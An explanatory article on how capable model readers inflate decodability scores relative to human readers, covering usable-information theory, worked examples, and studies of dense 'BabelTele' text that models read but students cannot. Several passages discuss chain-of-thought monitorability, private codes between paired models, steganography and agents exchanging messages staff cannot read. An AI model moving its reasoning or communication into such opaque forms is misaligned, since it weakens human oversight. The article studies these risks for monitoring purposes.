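# How proxy readers more capable than humans inflate decodability scores

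## What a decodability score measures and who does the reading

A decodability score measures how well a reader can recover a known piece of information from a message. Researchers use such scores on text that AI systems write, such as summaries and step-by-step reasoning, and on descriptions of what happens inside those systems. The system under study, called the sender, produces a message. A reader gets the message but not the material it is based on, and tries to recover a target that the researchers already know, such as the answer to a question or the whole original document.

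Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, scored summarising programs by the share of questions a reader could answer from their summaries. The questions were fill-in-the-blank sentences made from news sites' highlights of the articles. For an article about the football club Bolton, the three missing names were a goalkeeper with a new contract and two players the club had fined after a drinking incident. One program's summary covered the contracts but left out the fines, so its reader filled only one blank and the summary scored 0.33. A second program's summary included the fines and scored 1.00.

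The second summary never mentions drinking, though, so its reader has to guess that two players who paid a fine and apologised to the manager are the two in the question. Most people would make that guess without noticing. But the reader is still adding information, and another reader might fail to add it or might fill much larger gaps. The score therefore depends on the reader as well as on the summary. Eyal and colleagues used a trained question-answering program as the reader. Such a program is a proxy reader, a model that takes the place of the human readers whose understanding the score is supposed to measure.

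### Why people need to read the message, and why models do it for them

A summary fails if its audience cannot follow it. With AI systems, readable text also matters for oversight. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They argue that on hard enough tasks, a model of the usual design has to use the text as working memory, so some of its reasoning must appear there. They add that people may still not understand that reasoning, since a model could in principle give words its own meanings. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats the ability to monitor a model as a core part of the company's safety arguments, and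 predicts that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

Other messages describe a model's activations. An activation is a long list of numbers that a model computes internally between the words that go in and the words that come out, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The word can also refer to a single number, the output of one neuron (a small unit of the network). The numbers encode what the model is working with at that moment, but people can't understand them just by reading them. Researchers therefore have models describe them in words, and then need to find out whether the descriptions are any good.

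In practice, there is too much of this material for people to check it all. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than 5,000 hours to read them once. Later work moved from neurons to features, which are patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder picks out of the activations, and one such tool can yield millions. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) call it infeasible for people to interpret each feature by hand, and put the cost of having a model interpret a million at $200. Reasoning traces are numerous too, and Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) evaluated about 84,000 of them in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong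 Legibility of Reasoning Models*. Recruiting a panel of readers is also too slow for a developer who wants a new score after every change to a model.

A proxy reader's success shows that the message contains the information and that this proxy can extract it, but not that a person can.

Inflation is the proxy reader's score minus the score that human readers would get on the same messages and task. If a proxy answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and people would answer 60, the inflation is 30 points. Inflation is negative when the proxy reads worse than people do. The figure is meaningful only when the messages need to be readable by people. The chain-of-thought monitor that Korbak and colleagues describe, for example, is an automated system. Developers who deploy a particular model as the monitor need only that model's success rate, but it would be a mistake to treat that rate as evidence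 that people could follow the reasoning.

### Four ways of scoring

Researchers can ask the reader to answer questions, to reconstruct the original, to predict behaviour, or to rate how readable the message is.

Question-answering tests work as in the football example, but they differ in where the questions come from and how answers are marked. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, generated questions from a human-written summary and put them to a model that saw only the summary being tested. The model could decline to answer and score zero, which reduces guessing. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because blind guessing among four options gets 25% right on average. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, used four-option questions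 on passages that a language model had compressed into a dense mixture of symbols, abbreviations and languages. They gave the questions to both university students and a prompted model, so inflation can be calculated by subtracting the students' score from the model's.

Reconstruction asks for the original itself. In the Shannon Game, which Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin proposed in 1998, three people guess a document letter by letter. One of them can see the document, one has only a summary, and one has nothing. The fewer tries the person with the summary needs, compared with the other two, the more the summary conveys. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, put GPT-2 in the place of all three. A language model assigns a probability p to each next token, a word or piece of a word, and the surprisal of the token is −log p, so that unlikely tokens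 count for more. Adding up the surprisal over a document D gives I(D). With a summary S in front of the model the total becomes I(D|S), and with the document itself in front of it, I(D|D). The score is

Shannon Score = [I(D) − I(D|S)] / [I(D) − I(D|D)]

The numerator is the surprisal that the summary removes. The denominator is the surprisal that the document itself removes, which is the most a summary could reasonably be expected to remove. Egan and colleagues illustrate this with a news story about a whale's record migration, for which I(D) is 580 and I(D|D) is 52. A good one-sentence summary lowers the surprisal to 482 and scores 98/528, or about 0.19. A muddled sentence with many of the same words lowers it only to 540 and scores about 0.08.

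Perplexity is the average surprisal per token with the logarithm undone. It can be thought of as the number of equally likely options for each token, so if every token in a passage has a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Ordinary prose has low perplexity and strange text has high perplexity, so Zhu and colleagues use it as a sign of how far their compressed passages depart from normal language. It is a poor guide to whether people can understand a text, because some text that is hard to predict is easy to read, such as a list of unfamiliar surnames.

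The target of reconstruction can also be an activation, which is a list of numbers. A model reads a description of the activation in words and tries to regenerate the numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

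Predicting behaviour is a suitable test for messages that claim to explain a system. On this view, an explanation is valuable if it helps someone predict what the system will do with new inputs. This property is usually called simulatability. Early studies tested it on people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that later studies switched to language models because testing people is expensive and hard to scale. A model used this way is called a simulator.

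Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, split the test into two phases. In the first, participants see a yes/no question, the answer a "robot" (a language model) gave, and a follow-up question. If the first question were whether all birds fly, the follow-up might be whether some birds do. Participants predict the robot's answer to the follow-up, even if they think the robot will get it wrong. In the second phase, they also see the robot's explanation of its first answer. The score is second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy. A well-informed reader can often predict the answer without an explanation, so subtracting the first-phase accuracy avoids crediting the explanation for those predictions. Hong and Roth ran the test with people and with two language models, one weaker and one stronger.

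In OpenAI's neuron study, the simulator was GPT-4. It read an explanation of a neuron and predicted how strongly the neuron responded to each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true responses. Paulo and colleagues also use an easier task, in which the simulator only has to predict whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage.

Unlike the other three scores, a readability rating doesn't require anyone to recover anything from the text. Older ratings are formulas such as the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which depends on the length of words and sentences. *Not too long do read* (2025) applies seven formulas of this family to summaries of scientific papers. Newer ratings come from language models. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) prompt a model to give a chain of thought two grades from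 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. A completely illegible text can still get full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step. The rubric therefore grades what a text contains separately from what a person can get out of it, while a single accuracy figure from a capable proxy combines the two.

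### Kinds of proxy reader

The simplest proxy is a prompted language model, which is a general-purpose model given the message and the task in plain words, with no special training for either. Zhu and colleagues use models this way, as do Hong and Roth. This takes little work to set up, and the model can be given the task in exactly the same words as people. But its training covered far more languages, notations and facts than any one person knows.

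A trained decoder learns from messages of one kind paired with their targets. Researchers adjust its parameters until it recovers those targets well. Eyal and colleagues trained their question-answering program this way on news articles. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, has both predict the outputs of the system under study, and uses the difference in accuracy to approximate how useful the explanations would be to people. Some trained decoders take activations as input instead of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several that answer questions about an activation in words. These were trained on cases where researchers knew the answer from the text the original model had been reading.

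The simplest decoder of activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit on labelled examples to detect a single property, such as whether a sentence is in French. It is often just a weighted sum of the activations followed by a threshold. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) use probes alongside chain-of-thought monitors to predict unsafe responses. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can detect the property in the activations, but no person could compute that sum by looking at them.

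Researchers can also train the decoder together with the sender, so that each adapts to the other. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for a close match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be readable, or even to be about what the activation represents. The two models could develop a private code and score very well with it.

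The last kind is the judge, a model that rates how readable a message is for people without having to decode it. The grader of Emmons and colleagues is one. Papers use the word in different ways. Hong and Roth call their models judges, although those models have to predict answers that can be checked. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) falls somewhere between the two uses. Its model decides whether a summary holds enough information for a reader to answer each question on a list, and cites the supporting sentences, but never has to produce the answers. A judge's verdict is an opinion based on assumptions about the reader, and a very capable judge may assume a reader who is too much like itself.

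Researchers also choose how capable the proxy is, and they don't always want a more capable one. To test whether a strong model's reasoning helps a weak one, Roytburg and colleagues gave partial traces to two small models, with about 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, and recorded whether each reached the right answer. A weak reader is the right choice for that purpose, but its weakness doesn't make it a good stand-in for a person, because a small model can fail at arithmetic that a schoolchild could do and still follow a sentence written in four languages.

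## Why a stronger reader raises the score

A decodability score depends on the reader as well as the message. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the information in a message by how much it helps a given class of readers predict a target. A stronger class can usually get more information from the same message, and this is the main source of inflation.

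### Usable information

The theory calls a class of readers a predictive family, V. Each member of the family is a rule that takes a message and assigns a probability to every possible answer. One family might contain every rule that a neural network of a certain size can compute. Another might contain every way university students could interpret a passage in two minutes. Giving the students a dictionary or an extra hour would enlarge that family. Readers must be able to ignore the message. If some rule in the family gives a certain set of probabilities, the family must also contain a rule that always gives those probabilities, with or without a message. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that people easily meet this requirement.

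The theory scores predictions by log loss, which is the surprisal of the correct answer in bits, using base-2 logarithms. A reader who gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4 loses 2 bits, one who gives it 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who is certain and right loses nothing. The loss is largest when a reader is confident and wrong.

Let X be the message, Y the target, and f[X](Y) the probability that rule f gives to the true answer after reading the message. The symbol ∅ stands for having no message. Then

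H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[X](Y) over all rules f in V

H_V(Y) = the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[∅](Y) over all rules f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The conditional entropy H_V(Y|X) is the uncertainty the family's best reader still has after reading the message, and H_V(Y) is the uncertainty the best guesser has without it. The usable information, I_V, is H_V(Y) minus H_V(Y|X). It can't be negative, because the best reader can always ignore an unhelpful message.

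In practice, researchers estimate these quantities with models. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) fine-tunes one model on inputs and answers and another on the answers alone, then subtracts the first model's average loss from the second's. The same subtraction works for a single message, where the result can be negative. Frey and Ethayarajh explain that a negative result means the model would have done better by ignoring the message.

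### What happens when the family grows

Suppose that a family U contains every rule in V and some others as well. The best rule in V is still available in U, so the lowest loss in U cannot be higher:

if V ⊆ U, then H_U(Y|X) ≤ H_V(Y|X)

The proof by Xu and colleagues takes one line, because adding rules to V can never raise the minimum loss. If an added rule can decode a notation that no rule already in V can, the loss on messages in that notation falls.

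A larger family may also be better at guessing without the message, which would lower H_V(Y) too, so this does not yet show that usable information rises. Suppose 90% of the answers to a set of yes/no questions are "yes", and a message always reveals the answer. Without the message, a reader who can only give even odds loses 1 bit per question, while a more capable reader, who can also give "yes" a probability of 90%, loses only 0.47 bits on average. The message removes the whole loss for both readers, so it provides 1 bit of usable information to the weaker reader and 0.47 bits to the stronger one.

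We can be sure that the larger family gets at least as much usable information only if both families have the same best guess without the message. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) ensures this condition by assuming that every family can give any fixed set of probabilities. Every family's best guess is then the true frequency of each answer, so H_V(Y) is the same for all of them. Neural networks that choose among a set of answers normally satisfy this assumption. The condition also holds for people taking a multiple-choice test, as long as the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the options and the question itself contains no clues to it.

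The proof has two further limits. It compares a family of rules with a larger one that contains it, but a real proxy may not be able to do everything that people can. It also considers only the best rule in each family, whereas a prompted model is a single rule and a trained decoder has to find a good rule from a finite number of examples. Xu and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error, and this bound grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks with the number of examples. A large decoder with little training data may memorise its examples and do worse than a small one on new messages, so trained decoders need their own controls.

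Greater capacity raised scores in an experiment on medical images by Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*. They added faint artificial spots, standing in for lesions, to brain scans of healthy adults, then blurred the scans and added noise to imitate a weaker scanner. Neural networks of five sizes had to detect whether a spot was present. Usable information rose with network size for every combination of background and spot the researchers tried. They computed it on the training images, where memorising could help a large network, but detection on separate test images also improved with size.

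### Why Shannon information can't tell readable from unreadable

Shannon information, the standard measure in information theory, is usable information for a family that contains every possible rule, however long the rule would take to compute. In RSA encryption, for example, anyone may know the public key that turns plain text into encrypted text, but reversing the process without the private key takes an enormous amount of computation. A reader with unlimited computing power could still reverse it, so the encrypted text has exactly as much Shannon information about any target as the plain text. Xu and colleagues put its usable information at about zero for people and for any ordinary language-processing program.

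Under the data processing inequality, no computation on a message can increase its Shannon information about a target. A computation can, however, increase the usable information by doing work that the reader cannot do. Decrypting the text does this, and translating a dense code into English is useful to people for the same reason.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the related point that whether a string has any structure depends on the observer. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small secret number into a long string of digits. An efficient observer without the secret number can't distinguish the string from chance, while someone who has the number can predict every digit.

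If the best guess is the same for every reader, a stronger proxy's score is closer to Shannon information. This helps if the aim is to measure what a message contains. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) recommends high-performing predictors because they approximate the Shannon quantity more precisely. But a reader without limits would give plain text and any reversible encoding of it the same score, so the score could not show which version people can read. A stronger proxy therefore improves the estimate of what is in the message but can worsen the estimate of what people will get from it.

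### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer wants short notes that people can use to answer questions with four equally likely options. Without a note, everyone's uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Format A is plain text. Format B is a dense code of the same length, with room for some details the plain text leaves out.

Suppose that all readers are calibrated, so that answers they give a probability of 80% are correct 80% of the time. Suppose also that they are equally confident on every question and spread their remaining doubt evenly over the three other options. People who answer 80% of the questions correctly then give 0.8 to their chosen answer and about 0.067 to each of the others. They lose 0.32 bits when they are right and 3.91 bits when they are wrong. Their average loss is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 3.91, or about 1.04 bits, so the note has reduced their loss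 by 0.96 bits from the original 2.

| | People | Proxy | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A, plain text | 80% correct, 0.96 bits | 90% correct, 1.37 bits | 10 points, 0.41 bits |
| Format B, dense code | 35% correct, 0.04 bits | 95% correct, 1.63 bits | 60 points, 1.60 bits |

A developer who looked only at the proxy's scores would choose format B, from which people learn almost nothing. The proxy's scores are correct, since the code contains more of the answers than the plain text.

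The figures in bits depend on how readers distribute their confidence, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If people fully understood format B on about 13 questions in 100, knew which ones those were, and guessed at the rest, they would still get 35% right, but they would get 0.27 bits from the code instead of 0.04. If every reader, including the proxy, either understood fully or guessed in this way, people would get 1.47 bits from format A, and the proxy would get 1.73 bits from A and 1.87 from B. People would still do better with A and the proxy with B.

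Usable information, measured in bits, is also more sensitive than accuracy when a reader is nearly perfect. Lu and colleagues compared two training stages of one network on a task with three possible answers. Accuracy rose only from 96% to 97%, but usable information rose from 0.81 to 0.91 because the network grew more confident in its correct answers. A developer who relies on accuracy may therefore miss differences between formats once the proxy gets nearly everything right. But if the proxy is a poor stand-in for human readers, the more sensitive measure still doesn't give a better estimate of what people can recover.

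### Three parts of a proxy's score

A proxy's accuracy has three parts: what it would get by guessing without the message, what it gains from information people could also decode, and what it gains from information only it can decode. In the example, people and the proxy would both get 25% by guessing. Reading the message raises people's accuracy by 55 points in format A and by 10 points in format B. The rest of the proxy's score comes from information that people can't decode.

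| | Guessed without the message | People could also decode | Only the proxy can decode | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 25 | 55 | 10 | 90 |
| Format B | 25 | 10 | 60 | 95 |

Usable information excludes guesses, so the same split in bits has only two parts. Of the 1.63 bits the proxy gets from format B, people could also get 0.04, and only the proxy could get the other 1.60 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between two readers in the same way, as the usable information one gets from a message minus the usable information the other gets.

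The split is less simple when the proxy knows more than people before reading the note. Suppose the questions are about a famous event, and the proxy can answer 60% of them without the note, while people still get 25%. If format A then brings the proxy to 90% and people to 80%, the proxy's score overestimates people's by 10 points. But the note added only 30 points for the proxy and 55 for people, so all of the inflation comes from the proxy's prior knowledge.

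To detect this, researchers have to test both kinds of reader with and without the message, as Hong and Roth did. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives a general form of this test, which measures the usable information a message adds to what the reader already has. In a quiz, the reader already has the question and the answer options, and a model may be able to guess a good deal from their wording.

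Averages also don't show whether people and the proxy succeed on the same questions. If people score 80% and the proxy scores 90%, both could be right on as few as 70 questions in 100, with people alone right on another 10. The middle column of the table assumes that the proxy can decode whatever people can, as the proof does for the two families. Researchers can check this assumption by comparing their answers to each question.

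### When inflation changes the ranking

Developers often care less about the level of a score than about which of two formats, or which of two senders, is better. Inflation does no harm to that comparison if it is equal for both. A proxy that scores every format exactly 15 points too high still puts them in the right order and the right distance apart. In general,

proxy's difference between A and B = people's difference + (inflation of A − inflation of B)

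In the worked example, people score 45 points higher with A than with B, but inflation is 50 points higher for B, so the proxy's scores put B ahead by 5 points. More generally, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) states that comparing two systems by automatic scores alone gives a biased estimate of the difference in their human scores. Scoring more outputs automatically does not remove this bias and only makes the developer more certain of the wrong difference.

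Unequal inflation doesn't always change the order of the formats. If a proxy makes half as many mistakes as people, then on formats where people score 40%, 60% and 80%, the proxy scores 70%, 80% and 90%. The scores are inflated by 10 to 30 points and the gaps between formats shrink, but the order is still correct. The ranking may also stay correct when a metric unduly favours a system that people already rank highly, as *Favi-Score* (2024) points out in a study of machine translation.

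A proxy may rank senders in the wrong order when the same score means different things for different senders. Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found this problem with XCOMET, a program that rates translations. XCOMET had agreed with human ratings better than any other metric in a 2023 competition. Among Chinese-to-English translations with an XCOMET score of 0.7, those by the system that people rated best had an average human rating of −5.2, where 0 would mean no errors. Those by the system that people rated worst averaged −10.2. Compared with the human ranking, XCOMET swapped the top two of the 15 systems and moved the last one up to 12th place. It made these mistakes even though its ratings of individual passages had a good overall correlation with human ratings, at 0.65. Rating translations is a different task from decoding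 messages, but comparing average scores works the same way in both.

A reader's strength can also reverse a ranking when all the readers are networks. Lu and colleagues trained a network to clean up their degraded brain scans, then compared how well the detectors did with and without the cleaning. At one level of noise and spot brightness, the smaller detectors did better with the cleaned scans and the larger ones did better with the degraded originals. A likely explanation is that cleaning removed some detail that only the larger networks could use, but made the rest easier to use. The reversal also depends on the task. In a harder one, where the networks had to distinguish between no spot, one spot and two spots, the cleaned scans stayed ahead at every detector size, although the gap nearly closed.

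Outside the laboratory, too, the information that models get from a text can change without a similar change for people. Frey and Ethayarajh compared product listings on the online marketplace Etsy from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, and trained another model to predict those decisions from the listings. Usable information about the decisions rose by 0.143 bits from 0.645 bits in the earlier listings, out of a possible 1. They also asked people whether they would choose the products, and how likely it was that someone who had the listing and a few details about the respondent would predict that choice. Across 525 respondents, the estimated change was −0.015 bits (95% confidence interval −0.044 to 0.014).

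The difference between those two changes doesn't measure inflation, because the model predicted GPT-5-mini's decisions, while the people judged how predictable their own choices were. The human figure also depends on the respondents' own probability estimates and assumes that their choices were equally predictable without a listing in both periods. Still, a seller using a model to check whether listings were becoming more informative would have seen a clear improvement, while the survey found no sign of one for people.

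## Text that language models can read and people cannot

Format B was invented for the worked example, but language models can write and read a very similar code without being trained on it. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues published in June 2026, a model answered nearly all the reading-comprehension questions correctly, while university students given the same passages scored not far above chance.

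### Messages written for other models

Zhu and colleagues call this kind of text BabelTele. They gave a model a document and a short prompt that described the reader as an equally intelligent model, not a person. In the prompt, they told the model to pick the most compact word from any human language, replace conjunctions and long sentences with emoji or mathematical symbols, keep all the details, and write text that any language model could understand without a codebook. The model that wrote the text, called the compressor, didn't see the questions that readers would later answer.

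One of the documents was a Chinese court judgment about the sale of a flat. A line from the compressed version is

`K§15=>cert 180d post-deliv. π sued 2018-01-09(>3y).`

This is part of an argument that the buyer's claim came too late. Clause 15 of the contract made the ownership certificate due 180 days after delivery, and the buyer did not sue until 9 January 2018, more than three years later. American law students write K for a contract and π for a plaintiff, so a lawyer trained in the United States might read the line fairly easily. Other lines require Chinese. The central issue is 挂靠, an arrangement in which someone does business under another company's name, and the verdict is 驳回上诉,维持原判, the usual formula for dismissing an appeal and upholding the original judgment. The text defines π and several kinds of Δ (the defendants) at the start but never defines K.

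Zhu and colleagues describe such text as opaque to humans, which is a little too strong for this example. A lawyer who had studied in both the United States and China could probably work it out, given time, but very few people know all three of American legal shorthand, Chinese legal terms and logical notation.

To measure how far BabelTele departs from ordinary prose, Zhu and colleagues took ten long passages from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a summary and a BabelTele version of each passage. The Dale-Chall readability formula, which checks words against a list of familiar English ones, classed 36% of the words in the originals as difficult, 56% in the summaries and 80% in the BabelTele versions. The formula is meant for English prose, so it counts a Chinese word as difficult even for someone who reads Chinese.

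Perplexity rose much more sharply. For Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, it was 9.6 on the originals, 11.3 on the summaries and 177 on BabelTele. The average surprisal per token rose from 3.3 bits on the originals to 7.5 on BabelTele. Good compression should raise perplexity, because it removes the words a reader could have predicted. For the other seven models that Zhu and colleagues tried, perplexity was 14 to 22 times as high on BabelTele as on the originals. Models from some of the same families could still answer questions about the BabelTele text.

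### Students and a model on the same passages

Each of the ten passages came with three multiple-choice questions with four options each. Paid university students read either the original or the BabelTele version and answered the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions from both versions, and Zhu and colleagues averaged its results over three runs. They present the accuracies in a chart. The values in the first two columns below come from a summary of the paper in the newsletter ArxivIQ.

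| | Students | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 56.1% | 90.0% | 33.9 points |
| BabelTele version | 35.8% | 98.7% | 62.9 points |

The figures must be approximate, because thirty questions asked three times produce 90 answers, and 89 correct out of 90 would be 98.9%, not 98.7%. But they match the paper's text, which reports that the students' accuracy dropped while the model's stayed high.

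More than half of the 63-point gap already existed with ordinary prose, on which the students scored only 56%. The passages were long and the students were filling in a paid questionnaire, so some of them may not have read to the end. Changing the format widened the gap by another 29 points, because the students' score fell by 20 and the model's rose by 9. Since guessing gets 25%, the students' score could fall only 31 points before reaching chance, and it fell about two-thirds of that distance.

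The model's nine-point gain is probably due to chance, since it amounts to fewer than three questions out of 30. In a larger test with 214 QuALITY questions, Zhu and colleagues found that Gemini's accuracy fell from 97% with the originals to 88% with its own BabelTele versions. If 88% is closer to the model's true accuracy on the dense text, inflation on that text is about 52 points instead of 63.

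The students' loss is harder to assess. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many students took part or which languages they could read, and a group that knew Chinese might have done better. They list completion time among their measures but give no times. The gap of more than 50 points is too large to be due to chance in the choice of questions, but its exact size applies only to these students under these conditions.

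The students also never read the summaries, so the study can't show whether people would do better with a short text in plain English than with the full passage. A developer who wants to save space, however, would be choosing between the summary and the dense version. Zhu and colleagues report elsewhere that BabelTele keeps 99.5% "semantic fidelity" at 27.9% of the original length. They measure fidelity mainly by how many questions a model can still answer, so this score also comes from a proxy reader.

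### Reading text that another model wrote

Gemini had written the passages it was reading, so it might have been using a private shorthand. Its success would then be little evidence about other models. The larger test addresses this objection by having six models each compress the QuALITY passages and then answer the 214 questions from each of the six sets of compressed text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with readers in the rows and compressors in the columns.

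| Reader | Original | DeepSeek's text | Gemini's text | GPT's text | Claude's text | Qwen's text | Kimi's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94 | 79 | 83 | 90 | 90 | 79 | 70 |
| Gemini | 97 | 88 | 88 | 93 | 93 | 86 | 77 |
| GPT | 94 | 83 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 76 | 71 |
| Claude | 95 | 85 | 84 | 94 | 94 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen | 94 | 78 | 84 | 93 | 87 | 74 | 70 |
| Kimi | 93 | 80 | 79 | 89 | 90 | 72 | 69 |

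Models had no advantage in reading text they had compressed themselves. Kimi did worse with its own versions than with any other model's, and Qwen scored 74% with its own and 93% with GPT's. Across the six models, scores on their own text averaged 0.3 points below what we would predict from the reader's average score and the average ease of the compressor's text. So BabelTele is not a shorthand that only the model that wrote it can read well, and replacing the proxy with a model from another company would not remove the inflation.

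The score depends on which model compresses the text and which model reads it, but the compressor matters more. Average accuracy ranged over 20 points, from 72% with Kimi's text to 92% with GPT's, while the best and worst readers were only 8 points apart. The readers' ranking also changes with the compressor. GPT read DeepSeek's text better than DeepSeek did (83% to 79%), but DeepSeek read Qwen's text better than GPT did (79% to 76%). With 214 questions, differences that small could be chance.

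Some of the difference between compressors comes from how much they cut. On 180 documents from another collection, LongBench v2, Gemini removed more than 95% of the text, GPT-5.4 removed about 75%, and the others removed between 80% and 90%. GPT's versions may be easy to read partly because they are longer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because other models read Gemini's text better than Qwen's or Kimi's, even though Gemini cut the most.

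In all 36 combinations, the reader was less accurate than it was on the originals. The readers also wrote more reasoning before each answer than they did with the original text, by 4% for Qwen reading Claude's versions and by more than 400% for DeepSeek reading Kimi's. Zhu and colleagues caution that the extra reasoning may reflect a search for missing details as well as the effort of decoding. Either way, an accuracy score doesn't measure this extra reasoning, which for a person would mean more time and probably more mistakes.

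The models were not tested on the questions without a passage, so some of their success could come from guessing or from having seen the passages in training. In the table, Gemini scored 77% with Kimi's versions. It could have ignored a text that didn't help, so 77% is probably a rough upper limit on its accuracy without any passage. That limit is far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and only a direct test could show how much of the score comes from reading.

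Using a smaller proxy does not reliably solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues had five Qwen models read Gemini's compressed text. The smallest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 79% on the original text and 64% on the compressed version. A model with 397 billion parameters dropped almost as much, from 94% to 80%, and one with 27 billion scored slightly higher on the compressed text, at 81%. Even the smallest model scored well above the students' 36%, although the students answered a different set of questions.

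Such text can save developers money, because they pay for every token a model reads or writes. When Zhu and colleagues had pairs of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) send each other BabelTele messages, the agents used 39% to 44% fewer tokens and kept at least 96.6% of their original score. A developer could adopt this format, see that a model still understands the messages, and not notice that the staff can no longer understand them.

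### Scrambled words

In an earlier study, *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within ordinary words and asked models to restore the sentences. In the hardest version, any letter in a word could move, so "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They measured success by edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating two sentences. GPT-4 cut the distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals by about 95%. The other models did reasonably well when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but much worse when those moved too.

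GPT-4's success was surprising because language models receive text as tokens rather than letter by letter, and a scrambled word usually breaks into quite different tokens from the original. Cao and colleagues could not determine how GPT-4 did this. They suggest that its training data may have included many texts with errors, or that the ability appears once models are large enough.

They also tested whether models could answer questions from scrambled news reports, and here they included the control that the BabelTele study lacks. In a third version of each report, they replaced the letters with random ones, so that a model could only use what it already knew and what it could guess. Their measure is

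(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with original text − accuracy with random letters)

A score of 100% means that the model did as well with the scrambled text as with the original, and 0% means that it did no better than with random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8% with every word fully scrambled. The reports dated from March to August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

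Fully scrambling mathematical word problems lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, but it lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 53% to 30%. A developer who checked these questions with GPT-4 would conclude that scrambling hardly mattered, while one who used GPT-3.5-turbo would conclude that it made them much harder to understand.

It is less certain how well people would have done. Cao and colleagues cite several psychological studies of reading with jumbled letters, and accept that people can recognise common words this way to some extent, especially when the first and last letters are in place. They describe the popular version of the claim as an internet meme without specific scientific backing. They consider fully scrambled text hard for people too, but they did not set out to measure human performance, so their results can't give a figure for inflation. Any such figure would depend heavily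 on how much time people had. A patient English speaker can solve a sentence of anagrams with no extra knowledge, but more time won't help a reader of BabelTele who doesn't know what 挂靠 means.

### Shortened prompts

Another line of work shortens the instructions and documents that people give to a model. *LLMLingua* (2023) uses a small language model's perplexity to find tokens that a larger model can do without. Its tests showed that large models can restore the compressed prompts effectively. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, a theoretical paper from 2024, says that one advantage of prompt compression over summarisation is that the compressed prompt need not be readable by humans. It contrasts this with older methods of text compression, which had to produce readable text.

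A model restores deleted words partly by predicting them. If a prompt has lost the word "not", the model may fill the gap with the most likely words and produce a fluent but wrong version of the original. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) tested several compression methods on three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that all the methods appeared to increase hallucinations (confident statements with no basis in the source), mainly because information was lost.

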